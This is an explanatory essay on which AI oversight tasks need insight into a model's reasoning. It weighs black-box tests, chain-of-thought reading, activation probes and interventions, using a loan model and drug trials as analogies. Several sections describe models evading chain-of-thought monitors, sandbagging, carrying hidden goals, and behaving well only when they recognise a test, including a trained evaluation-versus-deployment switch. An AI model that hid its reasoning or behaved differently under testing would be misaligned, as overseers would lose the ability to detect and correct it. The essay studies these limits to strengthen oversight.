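# Which AI oversight tasks need insight into a model's reasoning, and which do not

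## What counts as insight into a model's reasoning?

AI oversight is the work of keeping AI systems acceptable to the people who rely on them and the people they affect. Its tasks include correcting faults, detecting bias and deception, assigning liability when a system does harm, and deciding which systems may go into use. People use "understanding" how a model reaches its outputs to mean at least three different things: reading the reasons the model writes out, detecting a signal in its internal activity, and explaining the mechanism behind an output. An overseer can have an excellent signal without an explanation, or written reasons without either. The common view that all oversight tasks require understanding is therefore hard to test as it stands.

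Suppose a bank uses a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) to screen loan applications, and the model turns down an applicant with a steady job, some debt and a middling credit score. The applicant wants to know why, the bank wants to know whether the refusal was a mistake, and a regulator wants to know whether it is part of a pattern. They may not all need the same evidence.

### From application to refusal

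A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. The model splits the application into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer combines them with a fixed set of numbers, the weights, to produce new lists for the next layer. The numbers passed between layers are the activations, and they differ from one application to the next. The final output is a score for every token that could come next.

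In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) built almost exactly this system for mortgages. They used Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 48 layers and about 12 billion weights, and restricted it to two answers, A for approve and B for deny. The applicant gets the mortgage if A scores higher than B, so the most literal reason for a refusal is that A scored lower than B.

Anyone who has the weights can repeat the whole calculation and still not know why the model gave its answer. At one multiplication a second, a person would need roughly 380 years to work through a single token, and would end up with the same two numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty to training: people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples, and nobody writes a rule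 about debt or labels the weights. Single neurons are not much easier to interpret, since one neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. A neuron that is active on risky loans might be just as active on weather reports.

### What outputs can establish

What an overseer can find out depends on their access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gave the usual terms for the types of access. Black-box access means submitting inputs and reading outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations and the freedom to retrain the model, and grey-box access is anything in between. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. It is separate from the other three, so an auditor could have all the weights without having seen the training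 data.

An overseer can learn a fair amount about the refused application from black-box evaluation. The overseer can resubmit it with a higher income or less debt and see when the model approves it. In a paired test, the overseer changes one attribute, such as the applicant's name, and compares the two decisions. If changing only the credit score in such an experiment changes the decision, then the credit score made the difference, whatever happened inside the model. That may be the most useful fact available to an applicant who wants to know what to do before applying again.

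Such tests work well for presence claims, meaning claims that a model has some behaviour or ability, because one observed case can settle them. Absence claims are harder to test. The claim that a model never penalises an applicant for an irrelevant detail covers every application it might receive, and Casper and colleagues point out that there are far too many possible inputs to cover, so testers have to guess which ones matter. Two models can also give identical answers on every test while computing them differently, one of them by a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar cases.

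### What written reasons can establish

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer. For example, a model that refuses an applicant might first write that the applicant's debt is too high for their income, which appears to explain the refusal.

It may not be one. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways in which the text can fail to match the computation. The answer may already be fixed once the model has processed the application, so that the sentence about debt is a justification after the fact. The model may need the additional computation that writing allows, while the words themselves carry none of it. Or the exact choice and order of words may carry information that an ordinary reader cannot see. Each failure calls for its own test:

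- For justification after the fact, plant a cue that changes the answer and check whether the text mentions it.
- For empty words, delete or alter steps and see whether the answer suffers.
- For hidden information, paraphrase the text and see whether performance drops.

No leading developer reports results on a full set of such tests, according to Davies and Bearman.

Results of the deletion test vary widely across models and tasks. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) covers 16 leading models, and for most of them, removing a written step did not change the answer. For OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained specifically to reason, the steps were necessary 74 to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, but only 24% of the time on medical questions. A good result on one task therefore can't be assumed to hold on another, even for the same model.

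The reasoning of newer models is not clearly easier to read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor did and is less likely to put incriminating information there. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it does not show that Astra's everyday reasoning is misleading. OpenAI still concluded that auditing needs techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

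For the loan, it is sensible to treat the sentence about debt as a hypothesis, which the overseer can easily test by lowering the debt, resubmitting the application, and seeing whether the decision changes. But the evidence then comes from this black-box test, and the written reason only helps the overseer choose what to test.

### What training data and documentation can establish

Suppose the bank trained the model on ten years of its loan officers' decisions, and those officers had turned down almost everyone from one district. An overseer who reads the records learns where a bad pattern could have come from and which tests to run next. The records do not show that the model learned the pattern, let alone that the pattern contributed to this refusal.

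They can, however, expose errors that are hard to find in other ways. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) retells the case of a model that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. This matched the hospital data because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have taken that treatment away. Because the model had fitted its data correctly, someone who knows how the data arose is far more likely to catch the problem than someone who only checks the model's accuracy.

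### What a probe can establish

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the products and flags the input if the total passes a threshold. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe training probes at Google DeepMind to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. They ran labelled prompts through the model, recorded the activations at a middle layer, and trained the probe to separate attacks from harmless requests. They then chose a threshold by weighing false alarms against missed attacks. Their best probes performed about as well as a full language model doing the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the work informed probes that now run on Gemini. A simple probe needs only tens to hundreds of labelled examples,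 according to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026).

Suppose human underwriters have reviewed several hundred of the model's past refusals and reversed some of them. The bank trains a probe to tell the reversed refusals from the sound ones, then tests it on refusals held back from training. In this test, the probe catches 85 in 100 of the bad refusals and wrongly flags 5 in 100 of the sound ones. The bank then runs the probe on the model's refusal of our applicant, and the probe flags it.

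The bank now has a useful signal from the probe but no explanation for it. The trouble could lie in the debt figure, the applicant's name or a misread date. The probe's record on labelled cases justifies acting on the signal, as with any other fallible test. The signal is enough for deciding which files a person should look at again. Much of what is called a need for understanding may be a need for a signal like this one. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about safety filters, which are meant to flag danger rather than discover its mechanism.

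People can read too much into a probe's results in two ways. The first is to assume that the model uses whatever information the probe finds. If a probe can recover the applicant's ethnicity from the activations, later layers may still ignore it. Barez and colleagues list "the model uses" this information among the claims that a probe alone cannot support. The second is to assume that a probe will perform as well under conditions different from those in which it was tested. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. Better designs fixed much of that problem, but they did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the probe. A bank that starts lending to a new kind of customer would have to test whether its figure of 85 in 100 still holds.

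### What intervention can establish

Mechanistic understanding is an account of which internal computations cause a behaviour, confirmed by intervening on those computations. The mortgage experiment shows how important it is to confirm the account by intervention.

Tripathy and Buckmann wrote 1,500 pairs of applications that were identical except for a name associated with Black or with White Americans. Approval rates were nearly the same, 27.13% and 27.27%. They averaged the differences in the model's activations within each pair to get a direction corresponding to the change of name. They then added multiples of that direction to the activations for 32 approved White-name applications. At full strength in layers 18 to 24, this turned almost all the approvals into refusals. Directions built from two White names, or from two Black names, had far less effect.

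This is stronger evidence than a probe could give, because the experiment changed the model's activations and its decisions changed as a result. But the strongest push was 40 times the natural difference, which was about 1% of the size of the activations at the layers in question. The experiment shows that racial information could sway a decision, though it doesn't show that it swayed any in ordinary use, where approval rates barely differed. To learn whether it affected our refused applicant, an overseer would have to remove the information from that one application and run it again. Even if the model still refused, some doubt would remain, because a model can hold the same information in more than one place.

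The researchers did not find a mechanism either. They tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, each meant to represent one concept, and found no feature for race. They could change the model's output but could not explain what their intervention acted on. A full explanation of the refusal would trace the debt figure from the page, through particular parts of the network, to the gap between A and B, and confirm each link with an intervention.

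Tracing a model's computation is not yet close to routine, judging by a survey by Barez and colleagues that covers methods up to mid-2026. Most methods explain the choice of a single token. This suits a one-letter loan decision but few of the other things people use models for, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to analyse. Applying these methods to the largest models can take an impractical amount of computing. An explanation may capture one pathway and miss others that do the same job, and researchers who find a mechanism may still be unable to control it. The field has no agreed standard for judging whether an explanation is right. Researchers can, however, extract millions of features from large models and reliably shift some behaviours, such as a model's tendency to refuse requests. Barez and colleagues regard the remaining obstacles as open problems, not fundamental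 barriers, but they also describe the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer as "largely untested".

### What people want when they ask for interpretability

Some of the confusion predates today's language models. In 2016, Lipton complained that researchers praised models as "interpretable" without saying what they meant. He found five aims behind the word: trust, clues about cause and effect in the world, assurance that a model will still work when conditions change, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fair and ethical decisions. He also separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from after-the-fact explanations, which may be helpful without describing how the model works.

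Different aims require different information about a model. A loan officer who wants useful information may be well served by three similar past applications and their outcomes, which reveal almost nothing about the model's computation. Trust is harder to define. If it only means confidence that the model performs well, Lipton argued, then a sufficiently accurate model already meets that standard and interpretability would serve no purpose. But accuracy is not enough if trust means confidence that the model does well by goals that nobody managed to write into its training.

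A readable model does not meet every aim either. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, chose a simple statistical method for its scores partly because people can interpret it. Borrowers can still raise their scores by asking for higher credit limits, without becoming more able to repay. Human loan officers, whose reasons banks have long accepted, are not transparent in any of the senses that Lipton examined. They explain their decisions after making them. People do the same in hiring and university admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often concealed discrimination.

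## What decides whether an oversight task needs it?

Lipton's list of aims leaves open whether each aim requires interpretability. A bank, for example, may want an interpretable model for the sake of fairness, but it might be able to achieve fairness another way. Krishnan (2020) built a philosophical argument on that possibility in *Against Interpretability*, and the argument can also be used to examine oversight tasks one at a time.

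### Krishnan's argument

Krishnan argues that words such as "interpretable" and "explicable" have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, so nobody can say whether a given technical feature makes an algorithm interpretable. She observes that people who complain about a black box often want something further, such as a justification for a decision or an assurance that it did not discriminate. They see interpretability as a means to that end, but other means may achieve it without producing anything that looks like an interpretation. She concludes that the demand for interpretability treats one possible solution as the problem, which hides the alternatives. People should name the end they care about and then ask what would achieve it.

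Suppose a regulator insists on an interpretable loan model to find out whether applicants get different decisions because of their ethnicity. A paired test on several thousand applications would answer that directly. Explaining the model's arithmetic would take longer and might be misleading. Tripathy and Buckmann found racial information that could sway a model even though its approval rates for the two groups barely differed.

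Krishnan also holds that explaining what caused a decision does not justify it. Pedeferri's (2021) summary, also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes her comparison with a person who, when asked for their reasons, describes how their neurons fire. Even a complete trace of how the debt figure led to the refusal would not settle whether that much debt is a good reason to refuse someone.

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) dispute Krishnan's starting point. They argue that neural networks are explainable and propose a theory of what makes them interpretable. If they are right, her complaint about vague language fails, but the rest of her argument still holds, because a precise definition of interpretability would not make interpretability the only route to fairness.

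### Ends with no obvious substitute

Krishnan claims only that substitutes exist in many cases, and she grants that she has made no decisive case for abandoning the concept. Some ends, such as scientific discovery, are hard to reach without insight into the model. Barez and colleagues note that a model trained on chess or Go may find solutions its developers did not anticipate, and that people can learn them by recovering the mechanism, which in that case is the end itself. But scientific discovery isn't an oversight task, so the example does little to support the common view about oversight.

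Assurance that a model has no hidden goal is a harder case. Suppose the bank wants to let a model move money on its own for months at a time. Good behaviour in tests is some reassurance, but a model with a hidden goal might behave well in tests too. The bank could instead cap how much the model can transfer, so that a hidden goal could do little damage. The cap is enough if the bank's aim is to avoid large losses, but not if its aim is to find out whether the model has a hidden goal, or if the model is only useful with wide powers. Krishnan's method gives no rule for choosing between these two descriptions of the bank's aim, and the choice can determine whether the task needs insight into the model's reasoning.

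Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2024) raise a different objection, from medicine. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, they argue that preferring accurate black boxes to less accurate but more interpretable systems may itself be a "lethal prejudice" that deprives patients of some of the benefit. A correct diagnosis only helps if the doctor acts on it. Suppose a black box is right in 95 of 100 cases and doctors follow it 70% of the time, while a more readable system is right in 90 and doctors follow it 85% of the time. If doctors are no likelier to follow correct advice than incorrect advice, they act on correct advice for about 67 patients in 100 with the black box and about 77 with the readable system. These figures are invented, and a trial would have to measure whether doctors do follow readable systems more often. The objection is to using accuracy as a stand-in for health, so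 it is compatible with Krishnan's advice to name the end, provided the end named is health.

So a substitute may or may not exist, and it would help to know in advance where to look. Five questions do much of the work:

1. Can someone check the output directly?
2. Is the claim one of presence or absence?
3. Do the tests resemble real use?
4. Can the system behave differently when someone tests it?
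5. Does the standard itself refer to reasons?

### Can someone check the output directly?

Anyone can check a completed sudoku without knowing who solved it or how. Mathematical proofs can be checked the same way if they are written in a programming language such as Lean, where a small program called a proof checker tests each step against fixed rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proofs an excellent job for language models, because if the model invents nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

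Computer proof checking now works at a scale where nobody could follow the reasoning. The first human proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, from 1995, ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof, which the company's model Claude wrote in 11 days, largely without help. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. People can accept the result without reading those lines or tracing Claude's activations.

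The same approach can establish facts about software, which is directly relevant to oversight. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Experts used to need years to do such work for a single project.

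People still have to judge whether Claude proved the right statement. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They cover 239 entry points into the libraries and inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. A library could satisfy all of that and still return wrong answers. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to the specification, meaning the exact statement of what the program should do. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that its output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

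Translation is another weak point. People usually write mathematics in ordinary prose, and an AI system can change its meaning when converting it into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, collect examples and argue that no algorithm can resolve all the ambiguities of mathematical prose. One example is OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up". They report that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof still proves the statement it contains, but checking it does not verify the written argument.

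Few oversight tasks include a way to check each decision. Whether the bank was right to refuse our applicant depends on whether that person would have repaid, which the bank will never learn because it didn't make the loan. For most decisions, the overseer therefore has to rely on claims about the model's general behaviour, and tests can support some of these claims much better than others.

### Is the claim one of presence or absence?

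Tests can settle presence claims far more easily than absence claims. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, build on this difference in arguing that regulation asks for more than tests can deliver. They give a verdict on four types of claim:

| Type of claim | Evidence from behaviour | Evidence from inside the model |
|---|---|---|
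| Bias or robustness stays within stated bounds | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has a capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| The model does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

Seth and Sankarapu call the evidence in the right-hand column "mechanistic", but they count probes as mechanistic evidence. An overseer could therefore meet the table's requirements without explaining any mechanism. The two bottom rows support a need for internal evidence, which is a weaker requirement than mechanistic understanding.

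The top row also shows that testing can support some absence claims. The claim that bias stays within a bound means that no larger gap exists, and it is testable because it concerns a rate in a known population. Suppose an overseer draws 300 cases at random from real use and finds no failures. A model that fails in 1% of cases would pass all 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the overseer can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%. In general, *n* clean results support an upper bound of roughly 3/*n* on the failure rate. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, the overseer needs about three million clean results, and no number of them can show that it never happens. Testing can therefore limit common failures well, but it is a poor way to rule out rare, catastrophic ones.

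The table has no row for claims that a model lacks a capability, such as the ability to help someone build a weapon. Barez and colleagues put these among the claims that most need mechanistic methods. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, but the tester may also have prompted it badly, or the model may be sandbagging.

In *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue for better behavioural tests because evaluators look at scores and neglect the behaviour that produced them. Two negotiators may win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. In robotics, a controller that could only switch its motors fully on or fully off matched conventional controllers on standard benchmarks, but such a controller can cause damage on physical hardware. In another comparison, walking robots with learned controllers performed about as well as ones driven by a simple fixed rhythm,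 until researchers added sensor noise and the learned controllers got much worse. In each case, someone could tell the systems apart by watching their actions or disturbing their surroundings, without looking inside them.

Some of the apparent limits of behavioural evidence may therefore come from crude tests, which is a good reason to improve the tests before concluding that an overseer needs the activations. But this doesn't overturn the table's bottom rows. Cherep and colleagues describe their programme as complementary to interpretability, and one lesson they draw from animal research is that failing to detect a capacity doesn't establish its absence.

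### Do the tests resemble real use?

The calculation with 300 clean results depended on drawing cases at random from real use. *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) shows how much the case for black-box evaluation rests on that condition. Shen argues that the ability to run a model at will is necessary and sufficient for trusting it, and that interpretability is neither. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse at first and then gradually stop.

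For Shen, trust always concerns a "contract", which specifies the inputs, the tasks and what counts as success. If the overseer has plenty of samples of the inputs the contract covers, they can estimate how well the model will perform, as in an opinion poll. If not, they have to infer how it will behave from its performance on something else. Shen's claim is convincing for estimation but much less convincing for inference, because an overseer who can run any input still has to work out which inputs to run. Shen accepts that interpretability can help here, by reducing the data an overseer needs and by helping when the contract isn't fully specified.

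Our bank can test its model fairly well by replaying last year's applications, though these are a weaker guide if the bank expands abroad or a recession begins. More subtly, using a model can itself make future cases differ from past ones. Using the pneumonia model that Lipton described would have changed the treatment that its data reflected, so more tests on the same records would have made the model look better supported without making it safer.

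Barez and colleagues describe two further problems that particularly affect language models. Developers train these models on much of the web, which may include the test questions, and even one copy of a test in the training data can inflate the score. If a model keeps learning after release, the test results describe an earlier version. An overseer can deal with these problems by using fresh questions and testing again after each change, neither of which requires insight into the model's reasoning.

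### Can the system behave differently when someone tests it?

All the problems so far would arise even if a model responded to testers as it does to everyone else. Evaluation awareness adds another, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently. Shen treats a model as a fixed function, meaning that the same input, including any random numbers it uses, always gives the same output. If that holds, a model can behave differently in a test only when the test input differs from a real one. The bank can therefore largely avoid the problem by sending the model old applications in exactly the format the live system uses. This is much harder with an agent, which acts over many steps in a changing environment that the tester would also have to imitate.

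The cost of failing to do so follows from Bayes' rule. Let S be the hypothesis that a model behaves well everywhere, and C the hypothesis that it behaves well only when it picks up signs of a test. For any set of test results D:

P(S | D) / P(C | D) = P(S) / P(C) × P(D | S) / P(D | C)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the results than the other. If both kinds of model would produce the same outputs on every test, the ratio is 1 and the results don't change the odds.

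Suppose an overseer is initially 60% confident in S, and gives 10% to C and 30% to an ordinary fault that shows up in 1% of cases. The model then passes 300 tests. A model with the ordinary fault would pass them all only 5% of the time, so the probability of that fault drops from 30% to about 2%. Confidence in S rises to 84%. But the probability of C, the hardest explanation to detect, also rises, from 10% to 14%, and the odds between S and C stay at six to one because the tests don't distinguish between them.

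Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states this limit in terms of probability distributions and calls it normative indistinguishability. If two hypotheses about a model give the same probability to every set of results that a test can produce, no rule for interpreting the results can do better than chance at telling them apart. The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
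- The model is flexible enough to respond to cues that go along with testing.
- At least two of the possible hypotheses agree in every tested situation and disagree somewhere else.

The theorem depends mostly on the last assumption. If two models agree on every test, it follows almost immediately that the tests cannot distinguish them. As Santos-Grueiro notes, the theorem does not show that any particular model is deceptive or that deceptive models are common. In practice, it means that adding more tests of the same recognisable type does not help.

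For example, in one simulation an agent crosses a grid with deadly lava tiles. Guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in "deployment" they are present only half the time. A robust agent avoids the lava regardless, while a conditional agent takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the robust agent failed 0.009% of the time and the conditional agent 0.008%. In deployment, the robust agent failed 0.024% of the time and the conditional agent 48.381%.

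Santos-Grueiro then trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one label when its instructions said that someone was evaluating it and another when they said it was deployed. About 1,500 examples were enough. With the original wording, the model chose the right label for every unseen request. With reworded instructions, it did so only 15.9% of the time, and in two-thirds of cases it produced no valid label. The switch was fragile, but rewording did not expose it either. In 1,440 attempts with reworded evaluation instructions, the model never gave the label it had learned to give in deployment, so an overseer would have seen many garbled answers but no sign of the deployment behavior.

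Santos-Grueiro infers from how easy this training was that ordinary training does not reliably rule out such models. This is weak evidence, because the training examples explicitly required the switch. It takes experiments on hidden goals to find out how often models acquire a switch that nobody asked for.

Overseers can also weaken the limit by making tests harder to recognise. Santos-Grueiro shows that the gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in use, measured as the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions, is at most √(2*I*). Here *I* is the mutual information between the cues available to the model and its true situation, a measure of how much the cues reveal. If tests and real use are equally common and the cues allow a correct guess 55% of the time, *I* is about 0.005 and the gap is at most 10 percentage points. A model that misbehaves in 30% of real cases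 would then have to misbehave in at least 20% of tests, where it would be easy to catch. If the model can always tell from the cues that it is being tested, the formula allows any gap. In practice, overseers don't know which cues a model can pick up.

### What internal evidence would have to show

Santos-Grueiro points out that recording activations could help distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only in tests, because the two may compute the same answer in different ways. If they do, the likelihood ratio would no longer be 1.

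But any two separately trained models differ internally in many ways, most of them irrelevant. A difference counts as evidence only once someone has shown that it tracks the property in question. The bank could show this for its probe in the previous section only because it had refusals that underwriters had already labelled. The probe flags 85 in 100 bad refusals and 5 in 100 sound ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of a bad refusal by 17. If the probe does not flag a refusal, the odds that it is sound rise by a factor of about six, which is useful but far from proof.

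Nobody has a comparable collection of models known to have acquired hidden goals by themselves. Researchers can train models to have hidden goals, but then they have to assume that a probe that works on those models will also work on models that acquired such goals by themselves. They also have to make sure that the probe detects hidden goals and not something else, such as whether a model recognises a test. If the probe responds to test recognition, and well-behaved models recognise tests as often as models with hidden goals do, the likelihood ratio is again 1.

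When a probe detects deceptive reasoning, Barez and colleagues want researchers to intervene on the model to check whether the detection was a false alarm. Explaining why the model deceives would take further analysis. Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects good behaviour in general rather than only under test conditions, and does not claim that current tools can provide firm guarantees. Internal evidence can thus overcome the limit on black-box tests, but only after it has been validated, which is hardest to do for the claims that most need it.

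### Does the standard itself refer to reasons?

The tasks so far concern what a model does or will do, but some rules concern why it does it. Suppose one rule requires the bank's approval rates for two groups to stay within two percentage points of each other, and another forbids the bank to refuse anyone because of their ethnicity. The overseer can check the first rule by counting. How to check the second depends on what "because" means. If it means that a different ethnicity would have led to a different decision, the overseer can use a paired test. If it means that ethnicity was among the reasons someone acted on, a matching pair of decisions may not be enough to show compliance, and it isn't clear what would count as acting on a reason inside a language model.

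Where a standard does require the actual reasons for a decision, there may be no substitute for them, because knowing the reasons is itself the goal. But the available explanations may not provide them. In the *Minnesota Law Review*, Babic and Cohen (2024) argue that the prevailing methods for explaining AI decisions often cannot reveal the actual reasons behind a decision, help people plan what to do next, or support judgements of blame. They think an explanation should meet such conditions before the law, or even morality, demands one. Otherwise, a rule requiring the bank to explain every refusal could produce a lot of text without telling any applicant why the model refused them.

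## What do drugs with unknown mechanisms show about AI?

Doctors prescribed some drugs for decades before anyone could explain how they worked. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used this history to argue that medicine should not reject an accurate AI system merely because nobody can explain its outputs. He pointed out that doctors often get good results without understanding them, and that they have sometimes harmed patients by trusting a plausible explanation instead of a test. He concluded that regulators should judge medical AI as they judge treatments, by whether it works in trials.

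London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they understand loads and materials well enough to calculate the result. Knowledge of the body is much less complete. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never receive approval, and half of those that reach the last stage of testing fail there, even though their developers usually had a theory of why they should work. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", a phrase that Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard later used to criticize the preference for accurate black boxes.

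### Lithium and aspirin

In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported that ten patients with mania had improved after he gave them lithium salts. Cade suspected that a toxin caused mania, and he had been injecting guinea pigs with patients' urine to look for it. He added lithium to some of the injections to help another ingredient dissolve, and noticed that the animals became placid. The toxin theory was wrong, and the guinea pigs may have been placid only because the lithium made them ill. But later trials supported the treatment, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for mania in 1970. Researchers have since found several enzymes that lithium inhibits, but have not established which of them, if any, accounts for its effect on mood.

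Doctors used aspirin to relieve pain for 72 years before they could explain how it worked. It went on sale in 1899, and in 1971 the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain and fever.

These examples show that a treatment can help people who don't understand it, but not that experience is a good enough guide to which treatments work. Doctors bled their patients for centuries, wrongly confident that it helped.

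### What a randomised trial establishes

Suppose patients who ask for a new drug survive more often than patients who don't. The drug may work, or the people who asked for it may have been younger. A randomised trial deals with this problem by assigning the drug at random. Grote (2023) explains in *The Allure of Simplicity* that random assignment makes the treatment statistically independent of age, severity of disease and other influences on the outcome, including those nobody has thought of.

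Each patient has two possible outcomes, Y(1) with the drug and Y(0) without it, and doctors only ever see one of them. But if a lottery decides who gets the drug, each group is a fair sample of all the patients in the trial, so the difference between the groups' expected outcomes equals the average effect of the drug:

E[Y | drug] − E[Y | no drug] = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

Nothing in this equation refers to how the drug works. The drug could be a black box, and so could the patient.

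A trial shows a drug's average effect on the people who took part, for the outcome that researchers chose to measure. A drug that helps on average may still harm some patients. Grote makes the same point about AI systems, which can perform well overall and still be wrong about a particular patient.

American law on new drugs follows this logic. Since 1962, it has required manufacturers to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective, meaning evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including studies in patients. For decades the FDA generally took this to mean at least two trials, and a 1997 law allowed it to accept one trial together with confirmatory evidence. Manufacturers must also show that the drug is safe for its intended use, but they do not have to explain why it works. If nobody knows, the FDA's rules require them to state that on the label, as lithium's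 manufacturers do. Evidence about mechanism can help confirm the result of a single trial, but it cannot replace the trial.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who have survived a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produce extra, irregular beats. In the 1980s many cardiologists reasoned that suppressing those beats would prevent deaths. The FDA had approved two drugs, encainide and flecainide, that suppressed the beats very well.

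The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs also saved lives. Patients first took a drug openly, so that doctors could check whether it suppressed their extra beats. Only those who responded went on to the randomised stage, where some received the drug that had worked for them and others received a placebo. Every patient on an active drug had therefore already shown the response that was supposed to protect them. The investigators reported these deaths in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991, after an average follow-up of ten months:

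| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The investigators stopped this part of the trial in 1989. They continued with a third drug, moricizine, but stopped that too because 17 of the 665 patients taking it died or had a cardiac arrest in the first two weeks, compared with 3 of the 660 not taking it.

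London's own examples are similar. For a long time, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it because they believed that taking more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Trials then showed that less drastic operations worked as well. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting the supplements to protect them, but those who took them got lung cancer more often than those who didn't.

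The arrhythmia trial supports London's argument, because a plausible account of cause and effect led doctors to give patients drugs that killed some of them. But the trial is equally a warning about testing. The drugs had already passed a test in every patient who went on to take them in the randomised stage. That test measured a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about, and the surrogate improved while survival got worse. AI benchmark scores are also surrogates, so an overseer who gives up on explanations and relies on those scores could repeat the cardiologists' mistake even without a theory.

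### What doctors know about drugs they can't explain

Doctors can understand some of what a drug does in the body without knowing how it treats an illness. They don't know how lithium steadies mood, but they know that the kidneys remove it from the body. They can therefore predict that ibuprofen and some diuretics, which slow its removal, will make an ordinary dose more dangerous. They also measure blood lithium levels, because a useful dose is close to a poisonous one.

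Like a probe on a model's activations, the blood test detects something internal that predicts harm. It is useful because doctors have compared blood levels with symptoms of poisoning in many people. The extra heartbeats were also an internal signal, and they did predict death, but nobody had checked whether changing the signal would change the risk. An overseer who trains a model until a deception probe stops firing would be taking a similar gamble.

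Doctors also use knowledge of mechanism to choose doses. Aspirin permanently disables an enzyme that helps blood clot, and platelets, the cell fragments that form clots, cannot make more of it. This explains why a small daily dose is enough to prevent clots. Even so, doctors wanted a trial before they relied on it to treat heart attacks. In a 1988 trial of about 17,000 patients, 9.4% of those who took low-dose aspirin died of heart attacks, strokes or related causes within five weeks, compared with 11.8% of those who did not.

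Knowing something about how a drug works also helps when no trial has tested it. The FDA extended the warning from the arrhythmia trial to propafenone, which the trial had not tested but which acts on the heart in a similar way. This was sensible because, if the FDA is wrong, some patients miss a drug that nobody has shown to prolong their lives, whereas patients died when cardiologists wrongly relied on incomplete knowledge to justify treatment. An incomplete theory can therefore justify caution without justifying approval, and the same could be true of an incomplete explanation of an AI model.

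### Where AI systems differ from drugs

Patients and doctors can recognise a drug trial, so good trials conceal who is receiving the placebo. Unlike a drug, an AI agent may also recognise that it is being tested, and a placebo wouldn't solve that problem. This evaluation awareness is much less of a worry for a system that only scores one medical image at a time, as it was for the bank's loan model.

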